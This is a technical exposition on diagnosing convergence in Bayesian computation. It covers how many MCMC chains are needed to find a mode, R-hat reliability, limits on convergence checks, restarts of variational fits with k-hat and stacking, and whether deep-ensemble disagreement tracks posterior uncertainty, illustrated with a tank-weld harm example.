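If each chain has a probability b = 0.05 of finding the mode, four chains will all miss it 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. For a 95% chance that at least one of M chains finds it, (1 − b)ᴹ must be at most 0.05. M must then be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 chains are needed. When b is small, the required number is about 3/b.

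| Fraction of starts that lead to the mode | Chance that 4 chains all miss it | Chance that 8 chains all miss it | Chains needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 14 |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 299 |

By the same formula, agreement among four chains is only weak evidence that there is no other mode. If another mode's basin contained 53% of the starting points, all four chains would miss it about 5% of the time. So when four chains land in the same mode, a user can rule out, at the usual 95% level, only other modes whose basins contain more than about 53% of the starting points. A missed mode with 40% of the starting points in its basin is still quite possible.

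M is the number of independent starting points, which may be smaller than the number of chains. Nested R-hat, for example, uses groups of chains that share a starting point. With 2,048 chains in 16 groups and b = 0.05, the chance that every group starts outside the basin is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. With 256 groups, it is about two in a million. Margossian and colleagues warn that if all the groups happen to start in the basin of the same mode, the variance between them will be far too small.

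The fraction b also depends on how the user picks starting points, and can differ greatly from the posterior probability of the mode. In the posterior that Vats and Knudson used, the density between the two modes is lowest at about 6.5. A chain with short steps usually ends up in the mode at 0 if it starts below this point and in the mode at 10 if it starts above it. If a user draws starting points from a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, almost three times that of the mode at 0, only about 5% of them are above 6.5. So b is about 0.05 for a mode that holds half of the posterior, and four chains would all miss it 81% of the time. If the user raises the standard deviation of the starting points to 10, b rises to about 0.26 and the chance that all four chains miss the mode falls to 30%.

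In Matsui Smola's experiment, b is almost zero because all the starting points are close to one centre. A thousand more chains from the same starting distribution would have agreed just as well.

### When agreement implies a small bias

Chains can also agree too early when there is only one mode. If they all start close together and far from the mode, they move towards it together, and their means may be close to each other long before they are close to the correct value.

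Margossian and colleagues work out when this can happen. They call a procedure reliable if agreement between the chains guarantees a small bias. The chains count as agreeing when B/W, the variance between groups of chains divided by the variance within groups, is at most a tolerance *δ*. The bias counts as small when its square is at most a second tolerance *δ′* times the posterior variance.

They solve the case where the posterior is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the starting points come from a bell curve with mean *μ₀* and standard deviation *σ₀*. The chains follow an idealised process in continuous time, in groups of *k* that share a starting point, and the user takes one draw from each chain. After a warmup of length *T*, the bias is

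(μ₀ − μ) e⁻ᵀ

and

B/W = 1/k + σ₀² / (σ² (e²ᵀ − 1))

The 1/k term is random error, and the other term comes from the starting points. That second term shrinks at about the same rate as the squared bias. Its size depends on how widely the starting points are spread, while the size of the bias depends on how far their centre is from the correct mean.

From the second formula, B/W falls to δ when

e²ᵀ = 1 + σ₀² / (σ² (δ − 1/k))

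From the first, the squared bias falls to δ′σ² when

e²ᵀ = (μ₀ − μ)² / (δ′σ²)

Agreement is reliable if the bias becomes small before the chains agree, so the first of these values must be larger than the second. Rearranging gives the condition that Margossian and colleagues prove:

σ₀² > (δ − 1/k) × ((μ₀ − μ)² / (δ′σ²) − 1) × σ²

If the starting bias is already within the tolerance, the condition is unnecessary.

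In one test, Margossian and colleagues use groups of 16 chains with δ of about 0.1, which corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.05, and δ′ of about 0.02, which allows a bias of 0.14 posterior standard deviations. For the check to enforce this limit when the starting points are centred one posterior standard deviation from the correct mean, the starting points' standard deviation must be at least 1.4 times that of the posterior. If the centre is five posterior standard deviations away, it must be at least 6.8 times. If a user centres the starting points five posterior standard deviations away but gives them only the same spread as the posterior, the chains pass the check when e²ᵀ reaches 27.7. The bias is then still 5/√27.7, or 0.95 posterior standard deviations, which is nearly seven times the intended limit.

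A user cannot check the condition directly, because it contains the unknown mean μ, but it helps in judging common ways of choosing starting points. Draws from the prior are usually spread widely enough. A fast approximation, such as a variational fit, gives starting points closer to the posterior but also closer to each other. According to Margossian and colleagues, agreement stays reliable if the approximation reduces the squared starting bias by more than it reduces the variance of the starting points. Spreading the starting points very widely is safe but slow, because the chains may keep disagreeing long after the bias has become negligible.

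The condition conflicts with the popular shortcut of starting chains at the highest point of the posterior. If all the chains start there, σ₀ is zero, and their agreement is no longer evidence that the starting bias has gone. Roy suggests that if an optimiser can find this point, a chain can start there and may need no warmup, which is sensible advice for getting one chain into a probable region quickly.

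Margossian and colleagues also tested the condition on a posterior with two modes, using 1,024 groups of 16 chains. The chains never mix between the modes, so R-hat is reliable only if it stays high. It stayed high even when the starting points were less spread out than the inequality requires, because some of the 1,024 distinct starting points landed in each basin. Margossian and colleagues argue that when R-hat fails on a posterior with several modes, the cause is often too few distinct starting points. This is plausible for the usual four or eight chains, as the table above shows. But more starting points help only if some can land in the other basin, which was practically impossible in Matsui Smola's experiment.

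### Why no finite list of checks is enough

More checks catch more kinds of failure, but Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of checks can certify that a chain has converged. Each check in the theorem averages a fixed function, such as a parameter or its square, over the chain's current distribution. The chain passes if this average equals the function's average over the posterior. These checks are much better than real ones, since they have no random error and compare the chain with the posterior itself.

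A chain can pass a check and still give the wrong probability of harm. Suppose the crack in a weld is 0, 1 or 2 millimetres deep under three equally probable theories, and the only check is whether the mean depth is 1 millimetre. A chain that visits the three theories with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 passes, because its mean depth is also 1 millimetre. If the deepest crack gives a harm probability of 0.62 and the other two give 0.02, the exact harm probability is 0.22, but the chain's is 0.14.

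A variance check would catch this chain, but a chain can have the correct mean and variance and still give the wrong harm probability. Suppose four equally probable theories put the crack's depth at 0, 1, 2 and 3 millimetres. A chain that visits them with probabilities of 0.31, 0.07, 0.43 and 0.19 has the correct mean and variance. If only the deepest crack is dangerous, this chain gives a harm probability of 0.13 instead of 0.17.

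The general proof works the same way. A list of *m* checks and the rule that probabilities add up to one give *m* + 1 linear equations. Matsui Smola divides part of the posterior into *m* + 2 regions and looks for a change in their probabilities that satisfies all the equations. There are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero change always exists. The posterior only needs enough separate regions with positive probability, and any posterior with a density over continuous parameters has them.

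The proof also needs a real chain that starts from this distorted distribution and keeps passing. At each step, Matsui Smola's chain stays where it is with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise jumps to a fresh, exact draw from the posterior. After *t* steps, a fraction (1 − ρ)ᵗ of the distortion remains, with its shape unchanged. The chain therefore converges to the posterior, but it passes every check at every step along the way. If ρ is one in a million, 98% of the distortion remains after 20,000 steps.

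The theorem still applies however the averages are combined, as long as there are finitely many of them. Even an infinite list of averages may fail to distinguish two distributions. For example, if a distribution on a circle has a density that differs from uniform by a small multiple of the sine of the angle, every cosine function has the same average under it as under the uniform distribution, so even infinitely many cosine averages would not reveal the difference.

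The theorem shows that the usual checks cannot prove convergence without a further assumption about how far from the posterior the chain could have started. It does not show how often chains that pass those checks are wrong, because its chain is highly artificial. Anyone who could make exact draws from the posterior, as this chain does, would not need a Markov chain, and the starting distribution is tailored to the list of checks.

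Under the theorem, a chain that passed a check on the harm probability itself would have the correct average harm probability. But an engineer can't add this check to the list, because it requires the exact harm probability, which is what the engineer is running the chain to find.

### The difficulty of testing for convergence by computer

Checks like these use only the output of a chain. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that it is also hard for a program that can examine the sampler's code to predict whether the chain will have converged after a given number of steps.

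The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The test receives the complete rule for the chain's moves, the starting point, and a correct upper limit on how long the chain takes to converge from any start. In one version, it must accept a chain that is within 1/8 of its target distribution by step *t*, and reject one that is still more than 3/8 away after many times as many steps. Either answer is fine in all other cases. If the upper limit on the convergence time is 1,000*t*, the problem is hard even when the chain to be rejected is still more than 3/8 away after 70*t* steps.

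When the starting point is given, such a test is at least as hard as every problem in a class called statistical zero knowledge. One problem in this class is to decide whether two programs that turn random numbers into outputs produce similar or very different distributions. Researchers believe no algorithm can solve every problem in the class in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

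If the test must cover every possible starting point, it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. A polynomial-time test would then imply that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Without the upper limit on convergence time, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

These results apply to every possible diagnostic, but only in the worst case, where the diagnostic must work for all chains that a program can describe. Particular chains can be much easier. Roy gives an example of a sampler whose distance from its target is at most 0.5ⁿ after *n* steps, so seven steps bring it within 0.01. Mathematicians have also proved that the chains for many common regression models converge quickly. However, Bhatnagar and colleagues state that no useful bound is available for most practical uses. A user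 may not know whether a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states converges in 1,000 steps or in 2⁵⁰.

### One long run or several

In 1992, statisticians disagreed about whether to run several chains. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for basing all inference on one long run and estimating its random error with standard time-series methods. Polson and Roberts, in *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, also averaged over one long chain and proposed a diagnostic for it. Gelman and Rubin (1992) argued for running several chains from different starting points, because their Ising model chains looked settled until they compared them.

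The argument for one long run is mainly about efficiency. Suppose a user can run 100,000 steps in total and each chain needs 5,000 for warmup. One chain leaves 95,000 steps for estimation, while ten chains of 10,000 steps leave 50,000. A long chain also has more time to cross from one mode to another. If a chain has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaving its mode at each step, it has a 99.3% chance of crossing at least once in 100,000 steps, but only a 39% chance in 10,000. The chance that at least one of ten shorter chains crosses is also 99.3%, because the total number of steps is the same. Splitting the run therefore doesn't make a crossing more likely if all ten chains start in the same mode.

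If the chance of crossing is only 1 in 10 million per step, one long chain has a 1% chance of leaving its mode, and so do ten short ones combined. But if b is 0.05 for the other mode, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent starting points leads to it, and the chains will then disagree. So the better choice depends on whether a chain can cross between the modes in the time available, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

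Roy favours single long runs for final results, because several chains may all start in the same mode and a longer chain may discover new regions. But one of Roy's own examples is a good argument for several chains. The target is an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the sampler proposes values from an exponential distribution with mean 0.2. About 5% of the target lies above 3, but the sampler proposes a value above 3 only about once in three million steps.

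After 1,000 steps, one such chain passed both single-chain tests for drift. A run of about 323,700 steps gave a mean of 0.778 instead of 1. Four chains started at 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 revealed the problem much sooner, since R-hat was still above 16 after 2,000 steps. The single chain failed even though this target has only one mode and therefore no barrier to cross.

The two sides also had different kinds of work in mind. Geyer has suggested running chains overnight, for a week or even for months. Gelman replied in a blog post, *A centipede many times over* (2010), that this may suit some complex analyses in genetics, but in his own work the model is always changing. For someone still adding and removing variables, a few shorter chains that show within minutes that a model is bad are more useful than a month of precise sampling from it.

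Later work has removed some of the reasons for the dispute. Margossian and colleagues point out that a graphics processor can sometimes run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one. Total warmup still grows with the number of chains, but the waiting time barely does. Margossian and Gelman treat the number of chains, the length of the warmup and the length of the sampling phase as three separate settings, so a user can run several long chains.

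The statistical tools have also become more similar. Vats and Knudson replace the variance between the chains' means with an estimate based on successive batches of draws, so R-hat can be computed for a single chain. Because R-hat is linked to effective sample size, the two sides of the dispute were measuring the same random error in different ways, at least for chains that have settled.

Running several chains is now standard, and R-hat is the default convergence check in widely used programs for Bayesian inference such as Stan and PyMC. There is good reason to run a second chain even when the sampler works well. Vats and Knudson also ran a single chain 500 times on the version of the two-mode test with longer steps, where chains crossed often. In two of those runs, the chain never left its starting mode, and a user with only that chain would have had nothing to compare it with.

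## Restarting variational fits

A Markov chain reaches the posterior if it runs for long enough, but a variational fit may never reach it because the posterior is usually outside the simple family of distributions that the optimiser searches. Restarts can show that an optimiser got stuck or stopped too early, but they can't show how far the best member of the family is from the posterior.

### The family, the objective and the optimiser

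A common choice is the factorised, or mean-field, family, which gives each parameter its own independent distribution. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains that this makes the optimisation efficient, but the estimates may be inaccurate when the parameters are highly correlated.

The usual measure of how close a fit is to the posterior is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fit *q* and a posterior *p*, it is

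KL(q, p) = average of ln(q/p) over draws from q

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly without knowing the posterior, so the optimiser maximises a related quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, which needs only the prior and the likelihood:

ELBO = average of ln(prior × likelihood / q) over draws from q = ln Z − KL(q, p)

*Z* is the sum of all the products of prior and likelihood, which is 0.60 in the tank example. *Z* is the same for every fit, so the fit with the highest ELBO also has the lowest KL divergence.

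Suppose the family for the tank contains only two distributions, one with all its probability on the sound weld and one with all of it on the crack. Their ELBOs are ln 0.42 = −0.87 and ln 0.18 = −1.71. Since ln Z = ln 0.60 = −0.51, their KL divergences are 0.36 and 1.20. In a real problem Z is unknown, so the user can see the ELBO of −0.87 but not the KL divergence of 0.36. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues therefore consider the ELBO nearly useless for judging how well a fit matches the posterior (*Yes, but Did It Work?*, 2018).

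Coordinate ascent, a widely used optimiser, updates the distribution of one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. *Variational Inference* (2016) describes it as climbing the ELBO to a local optimum, a fit that no small change improves. The ELBO generally has several local optima, and *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) notes that the result is sensitive to the starting point. Other optimisers follow random estimates of the ELBO's slope. The best known is automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), which many statistical programs include.

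### Why a fit settles on one mode

The KL divergence averages over draws from the fit, so it heavily penalises a fit for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. It barely penalises a fit for missing a region that the posterior covers, since few draws land there.

Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in a bell curve centred at 0 and 20% in one centred at 3. A bell curve matching the larger mode has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, and one matching the smaller mode has ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. If each mode has a standard deviation of 0.2, a wide bell curve with the same mean and variance as the whole posterior has a divergence of about 9.1, because much of its probability falls in the gap between the modes. The optimiser therefore settles on one mode, and which one depends on where it starts.

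Reversing the divergence so that it averages over draws from the posterior would favour the wide curve, but the user doesn't have those draws.

The same asymmetry often, but not always, makes fits too narrow. When Yao and colleagues used ADVI to fit a standard model of a teaching programme's effects in eight schools, it overestimated the variance of all eight effects.

### What restarts reveal

Restarts reveal local optima when different starting points lead to different fits. Topic models, which sort the words in a collection of texts into themes, are a well-known example. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) is a book chapter about this problem in topic models.

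Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, show how much the answers can differ from one run to another. They fitted topic models to the 2,025 paragraphs of *Pride and Prejudice*, using 30 Markov chains with random starting points. For the five-topic model, they compared the topics to which the chains assigned the novel's first paragraph. The topic's top words included "wickham" and "lydia" in one chain, "bingley" and "collins" in another, and "lady" and "catherine" in a third. They weighted the chains by how well each predicted words, and no chain received more than 0.20 of the weight.

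Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020), in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*, turn the comparison into a test by running several optimisers in parallel and computing R-hat over the last 100 steps for the numbers that define each fit, such as its means and variances. Once every R-hat is below 1.1, they start averaging the steps to remove the optimiser's random noise. On a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits, four runs gave a maximum R-hat of 4.8, which showed that they had ended in different optima. However, neural networks have interchangeable parts, like the compartments in the drug model, so the four fits might still have led to the same decisions.

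A low R-hat in this test means only that the optimisers agree on the best fit, which may still be far from the posterior.

Restarts can also reveal unfinished optimisation. A common rule is to stop when the ELBO barely changes from step to step. Dhaka and colleagues found that this rule stopped too early on regressions whose exact posterior belonged to the variational family, so that all the error came from the optimiser. On the real Boston dataset, the rule stopped after 2,100 steps with an error of 0.02 in the posterior mean, while their own method took 5,900 steps and reduced the error to 0.001. These comparisons used one run per method, so the improvement came from the better stopping rule and averaging, not from restarts. But runs that stop early from different starting points usually end in different places, so the user can treat their spread as a warning.

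### Twenty paths instead of one

*Pathfinder* (Zhang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) presents a variational method with restarts built in. Each run starts at a random point and climbs towards a peak of the posterior density. At every step, the program constructs a normal distribution from the local slope and curvature, and it keeps the one from each run with the highest estimated ELBO. The multi-path version does 20 runs, takes 100 draws from each run's distribution, and picks 100 draws from the pool. A draw's chance of selection is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, divided by its density under the normal distribution that produced it.

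Zhang and colleagues tested this on 20 models with trusted reference draws. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using 5 paths instead of 20 increased the median distance by 5.4% on average, and using 40 reduced it by only 1.1%. Most of the remaining distance therefore came from sources that more restarts don't reduce, such as the shape of the bell curves and the small number of draws.

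Restarts made a large difference for one model of basketball data, whose posterior has several modes. A single path often got trapped in a minor mode. The median distance for ADVI was less than a tenth of that for single paths, because the noise in its steps helps it escape minor modes. Multi-path Pathfinder did about as well as ADVI, but it still produced some extreme errors with five paths. These errors disappeared with 20 paths.

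Zhang and colleagues warn that the selection step cannot recover when all the paths are trapped in minor modes. It can discard a bad path only if another path has found something better. They also show that paths can agree on a major mode and miss the others. Their example is a model with 3,075 parameters that uses gene activity to distinguish ovarian tumours from normal tissue. They estimate that its posterior has hundreds of modes that matter. From the default starting points, the paths tended to end near the mode where every gene has almost no effect, and their predictions were very poor. Paths that started from reference draws found other modes, but a user who had such draws would not need Pathfinder.

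### An error that every restart repeats

The error of the family itself is a shared error. It is the same wherever the optimiser starts, so restarts reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the posterior for two parameters, x₁ and x₂, is a bell curve in which each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The family contains all pairs of independent bell curves. For a fit with the correct means and with variances v₁ and v₂,

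KL(q, p) = ½ [(v₁ + v₂)/0.19 − 2 + ln 0.19 − ln v₁ − ln v₂]

The number 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives 1/0.19 = 1/v₁, and the same holds for v₂, so the best fit has a variance of 0.19 for each parameter instead of 1. This is the variance x₁ would have if x₂ were known. The posterior is a long, thin ridge along the diagonal, and a fit with independent parameters has to be narrow in every direction to avoid putting probability beside the ridge.

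Wrong means only add to the divergence, and there is a single lowest point, so every restart that finishes ends up with this fit.

Suppose that harm occurs when x₁ is above 2. Under the posterior, 2 is two standard deviations from the mean, so the probability of harm is 0.023. The fit has a standard deviation of √0.19 = 0.436, so 2 is 4.6 standard deviations from its mean and the fit gives a harm probability of about 0.000002. A thousand restarts would all give this number, which is 10,000 times too low.

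Better optimisation can make the highest estimate among the runs less accurate. In this example, each coordinate ascent update sets the mean of one parameter to 0.9 times the current mean of the other. If one run starts with a mean of 3 for x₂ and another with −3, then after five rounds their means for x₁ are 1.16 and −1.16. The first run gives a harm probability of 0.027, which is close to the correct 0.023 only by chance, and the second gives practically zero. The disagreement correctly shows that the runs have not converged. After 50 rounds the runs agree, but both give a harm probability of 0.000002, far below the correct value.

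A family that allows correlations would contain this posterior and give the correct answer, but it has many more parameters to optimise. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the version of ADVI that allows correlations varied more from run to run than the factorised version. It had more than double the median error of single-path Pathfinder on nine of 20 models, compared with eight for the factorised version. A richer family can thus replace an error that restarts can't reveal with optimisation error, which makes the runs disagree.

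### Checking a fit against the posterior

Yao and colleagues propose a check that can detect the error of the family. It compares a fit with the posterior instead of with other fits. The user takes draws from the fit and computes an importance ratio for each:

r = prior × likelihood / density of the fit

If the fit equals the posterior, every ratio is the same. If the fit is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have very large ratios, because the posterior is much denser there than the fit. The check measures how heavy the upper tail of the ratios is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ones, for example the largest 95 of 1,000. The fitted shape parameter, k-hat, estimates a number *k* such that the average of rᵃ is finite for powers *a* below 1/k and infinite for powers above it.

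When k-hat is below 0.5, the ratios have finite variance, and Yao and colleagues regard the fit as close to the posterior. They consider the fit imperfect but usable when k-hat is between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable when it is above 0.7. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) still uses 0.7 as the limit for accepting a fit.

For the two correlated parameters, k can be calculated exactly. Along the diagonal, the variance is 1.9 for the posterior and 0.19 for the fit. At a distance *t* from the centre, the ratio r grows like exp(2.37t²) and the fit's density falls like exp(−2.63t²). The average of rᵃ is therefore finite only if a is below 2.63/2.37 = 1.11, which gives k = 1/1.11 = 0.9. Because k is well above 0.7, the check would, with enough draws, reject the fit that every restart agrees on.

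The check would not give the right harm probability, though. Normally, the user can correct a fit by weighting each draw by its ratio. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) makes this more stable by replacing the largest ratios with values from the fitted Pareto curve. But 10,000 draws from this fit have only about a 2% chance of including even one with x₁ above 2, and without such a draw, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

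A fit can also pass the k check and still underestimate the probability of harm. In this example, k equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 gives a k of 0.6, which counts as usable. The fit then has a standard deviation of 0.8 and puts the harm probability at 0.006, about a quarter of the correct value. Weighting the draws would help here, since about 60 of 10,000 have x₁ above 2.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on logistic regressions with increasingly correlated inputs. K-hat rose with the correlation, and the errors jumped at around 0.7. Meanwhile, the fits' average score for predicting new data improved, because correlated inputs make prediction easier. A user who monitored only that score would have thought the fits were getting better.

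K-hat does not directly measure accuracy. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) found that a fit with a k-hat of 0.40 was less accurate than one with 0.55, and recommends k-hat only for deciding whether the importance weights are trustworthy. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, k-hat did not track the errors in those estimates. K-hat reflects all parameters jointly, so it can be high even when the one quantity the user needs is accurate.

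### A mode that no fit has reached

K-hat can miss a whole mode because all the draws come from the fit. In the posterior with modes at 0 and 3, a fit that matches the larger mode, at 0, never produces a draw near 3. Every draw has the same importance ratio, 0.8 times the constant Z, so k is 0 and the fit passes the check. If theories near 0 give a harm probability of 0.02 and those near 3 give 0.62, the exact answer is 0.14, but the fit gives 0.02.

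Yao and colleagues call the k-hat check local for this reason and recommend starting fits from widely spread points to find other modes. Restarts and k-hat therefore complement each other, but neither detects a mode that no fit has reached.

A missed mode can sometimes be detected indirectly. Yao and colleagues used ADVI on a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 gene measurements and 72 observations. The fit missed one of two modes for some parameters, and k-hat was 9.8. They expect this to be typical of models with many parameters, because missing a mode for one parameter usually distorts the joint distribution enough to raise k-hat.

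Their second check can find missed modes because it doesn't depend on draws from the fit. The user draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from each draw, fits the model to each dataset, and records whether the fits tend to lie above or below the values that generated the data. But the check measures average performance over simulated datasets. In the leukaemia model, one gene's effect passed the check because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, although the fit to the real data strongly underestimated the effect.

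### What to do with fits that disagree

Suppose restarts on the tank produce four fits, three with all their probability on the sound weld and one with all of it on the crack. The exact harm probability is 0.20, and common ways of combining the fits give very different estimates of it.

| Rule | Weight on the crack | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fit with the highest ELBO | 0 | 0.02 |
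| Average the four fits equally | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Weight each fit by prior × likelihood | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| Remove duplicates, then weight by prior × likelihood | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weight by predictive performance (stacking) | 0 | 0.02 |

Keeping only the fit with the highest ELBO is reasonable if the other fits are optimiser failures. If they are real modes, this rule discards them and hides the disagreement completely. It may not even keep the most probable mode. Suppose one mode holds 60% of the posterior and is shaped like the correlated bell curve above, while another holds 40% and has independent parameters. The best factorised fit to the larger mode has a divergence of 0.83 from it because of the correlation. Leaving out ln Z, which both fits share, the ELBO is ln 0.6 − 0.83 = −1.34 for the fit to the larger mode and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for the fit to the smaller one, so the rule keeps the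 smaller mode.

Averaging the fits equally preserves some of their disagreement, but the total weight on each distinct solution depends on the starting points, just as the number of chains in each group does.

Weighting by prior times likelihood gives the correct answer if the fits cover every mode, each fit matches its mode, and each mode counts only once. Multi-path Pathfinder's selection rule violates the last condition because it divides by the density of only the bell curve that produced the draw, so a mode found by three paths counts about three times. Dividing by the average density of all the bell curves would correct this, but Zhang and colleagues chose the rule that needs less computation. Poor fits leave few draws with substantial weight, which is a useful warning sign. On a model of motorcycle crash data, the 100 selected draws included only four distinct ones.

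Stacking, which Yao, Vehtari and Gelman recommend, first estimates how well each run would have predicted each data point if that point had been left out. It then chooses the weights that give the combined runs the best total predictive score. Duplicate runs do no harm, because two identical runs share the weight that one would have received.

However, the stacking weights are not posterior probabilities. In one test, the model assumed a single centre, but half of the data came from a distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10. The exact posterior put almost all its probability on one of the two centres and so described only half of the data. Stacking gave that centre a weight of 0.52 and produced much better predictions, which is an advantage when the model is wrong.

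Stacking ignores the prior probability of each theory, which can be a disadvantage for a harm estimate. The only data point for the tank is a clean scan, which has probability 0.84 if the weld is sound and 0.36 if there is a crack, so stacking puts all the weight on the sound weld. One scan is far too little data for stacking, but it illustrates the problem. Even if 99% of old tanks had cracks, which would make the posterior probability of a crack 98%, stacking would still choose the sound weld.

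Stacking may also end the search for modes too early. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman stop adding runs when the predictive score levels off, since they see no need to find every mode that makes the same predictions. They acknowledge that the runs may still have missed a mode. Two theories can predict all past data equally well but predict different results for an action nobody has tried, such as raising the pressure in the tank. The score would then give no reason to keep looking for the theory that predicts harm.

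## Deep ensembles and whether their spread measures posterior uncertainty

Disagreement between restarted variational fits is a sign of error, but users want the networks in a deep ensemble to disagree wherever the data don't determine the answer. Random starting weights make the networks disagree, but the amount of disagreement may not match the posterior uncertainty. In a simple model with an exact solution, it matches only if the starting weights have the same spread as the prior.

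### Turning several networks into a number

To train one network, a program draws random starting weights and goes through the data in small batches, in random order. After each batch, it shifts the weights slightly to make the data more probable. To build a deep ensemble, the user repeats this procedure with new random numbers for each network, then averages the networks' predictions.

One measure of the spread is the variance of these predictions. Another uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a harm probability *p*, the entropy in nats is

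H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when harm is certain or impossible and peaks at 0.69 nats when p, the predicted probability of harm, is 0.5. The ensemble's spread is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose seven of ten networks give the tank a harm probability of 0.02 and three give 0.62. The average prediction is 0.20, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The individual entropies are 0.10 and 0.66, which average 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.27 nats. The spread is the difference, 0.23 nats. If all ten networks gave 0.20, the average prediction would be the same but the spread would be zero. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to doctors who contradict each other and the second to doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis.

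### Two weights and one data point

Suppose the extra strain in the tank's wall is w₁ times the rise in pressure plus w₂ times the rise in temperature. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the only test so far, the engineer raised pressure and temperature by one unit each and measured a strain of exactly 2, so she knows that w₁ + w₂ = 2 but not how much of the strain came from each cause. She next wants to raise the pressure alone by one unit, which will cause a strain of w₁.

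Gradient descent trains a linear model by reducing the squared error ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. A run that starts with weights of 0.6 and −0.4 ends with 1.5 and 0.5, while one that starts with −0.5 and 0.7 ends with 0.4 and 1.6. Both runs fit the test perfectly, but they predict different strains for the pressure alone, 1.5 and 0.4.

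In general, a run that starts with weights *a* and *b* ends with

w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2 and w₂ = 1 − (a − b)/2

If a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the predictions of w₁ have mean 1 and variance α²/2.

The exact posterior has the same form. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the prior, here 1. Under this prior, the sum and the difference of the weights are independent, so learning the sum leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged. The posterior for w₁ then has a mean of 1 and a variance of τ²/2. The ensemble's standard deviation is α/τ times the posterior's, so each trained model is an exact draw from the posterior only if α equals τ.

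Suppose harm means a strain above 2, which is more than the tank has already survived. The exact probability of harm is then 7.9%, but the ensemble's estimate depends on how the user chose the starting weights.

| Standard deviation of starting weights | Standard deviation of predicted strain | Share of models that predict harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the prior) | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | practically 0% |
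| 10 | 7.1 | 44% |
| 0 (one shared start) | 0 | 0% or 100% |

All of these ensembles fit the data perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The ensemble gets the relative sizes of the uncertainties right. Every model predicts a strain of 2 for a repeat of the first test, where the posterior has no uncertainty. For raising the pressure and lowering the temperature by the same amount, the prediction is a − b. Its variance is 2α², four times the variance for raising the pressure alone, and the posterior variances have the same ratio. So a user can rank actions by how uncertain their outcomes are, even if every standard deviation is ten times too small. This ranking depends on using the same ratio of α to τ for every weight.

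### When disagreement depends on the training procedure

Young proves the general version of this result for a linear model with more weights than data points, trained on noise-free data by gradient descent in very small steps until the fit is perfect. For any new input, let *r* be the length of the part that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is α²r², while the posterior variance is τ²r². For the pressure alone, r² is ½.

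In a test with 60 weights, 20 data points and ensembles of 256 models, the variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Young increased the scale of the starting weights about 300-fold, and the ensemble's variance was correct only where that scale equaled the prior's.

The coin-toss example, in which every network learned to answer 0.5, illustrates a second theorem. It concerns epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty about an outcome that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. The theorem assumes that the networks can produce the correct average prediction, that no other solution is as good, and that longer training brings every network closer to that prediction from any starting point. Under these assumptions, any reasonable measure of disagreement falls to zero as training continues, while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The assumptions fit networks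 trained on a huge supply of simulated problems better than an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset.

Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. The proofs establish this at two extremes, one where the training objective fully determines the prediction and one where it leaves some directions entirely free. Young places practical ensembles between the two, since users stop training early and tune the starting scale. There is no proof that the spread of such ensembles must be badly wrong, but there is also no general reason for it to be right. Users normally choose the starting scale to make training work well, and it may not match their beliefs about the weights.

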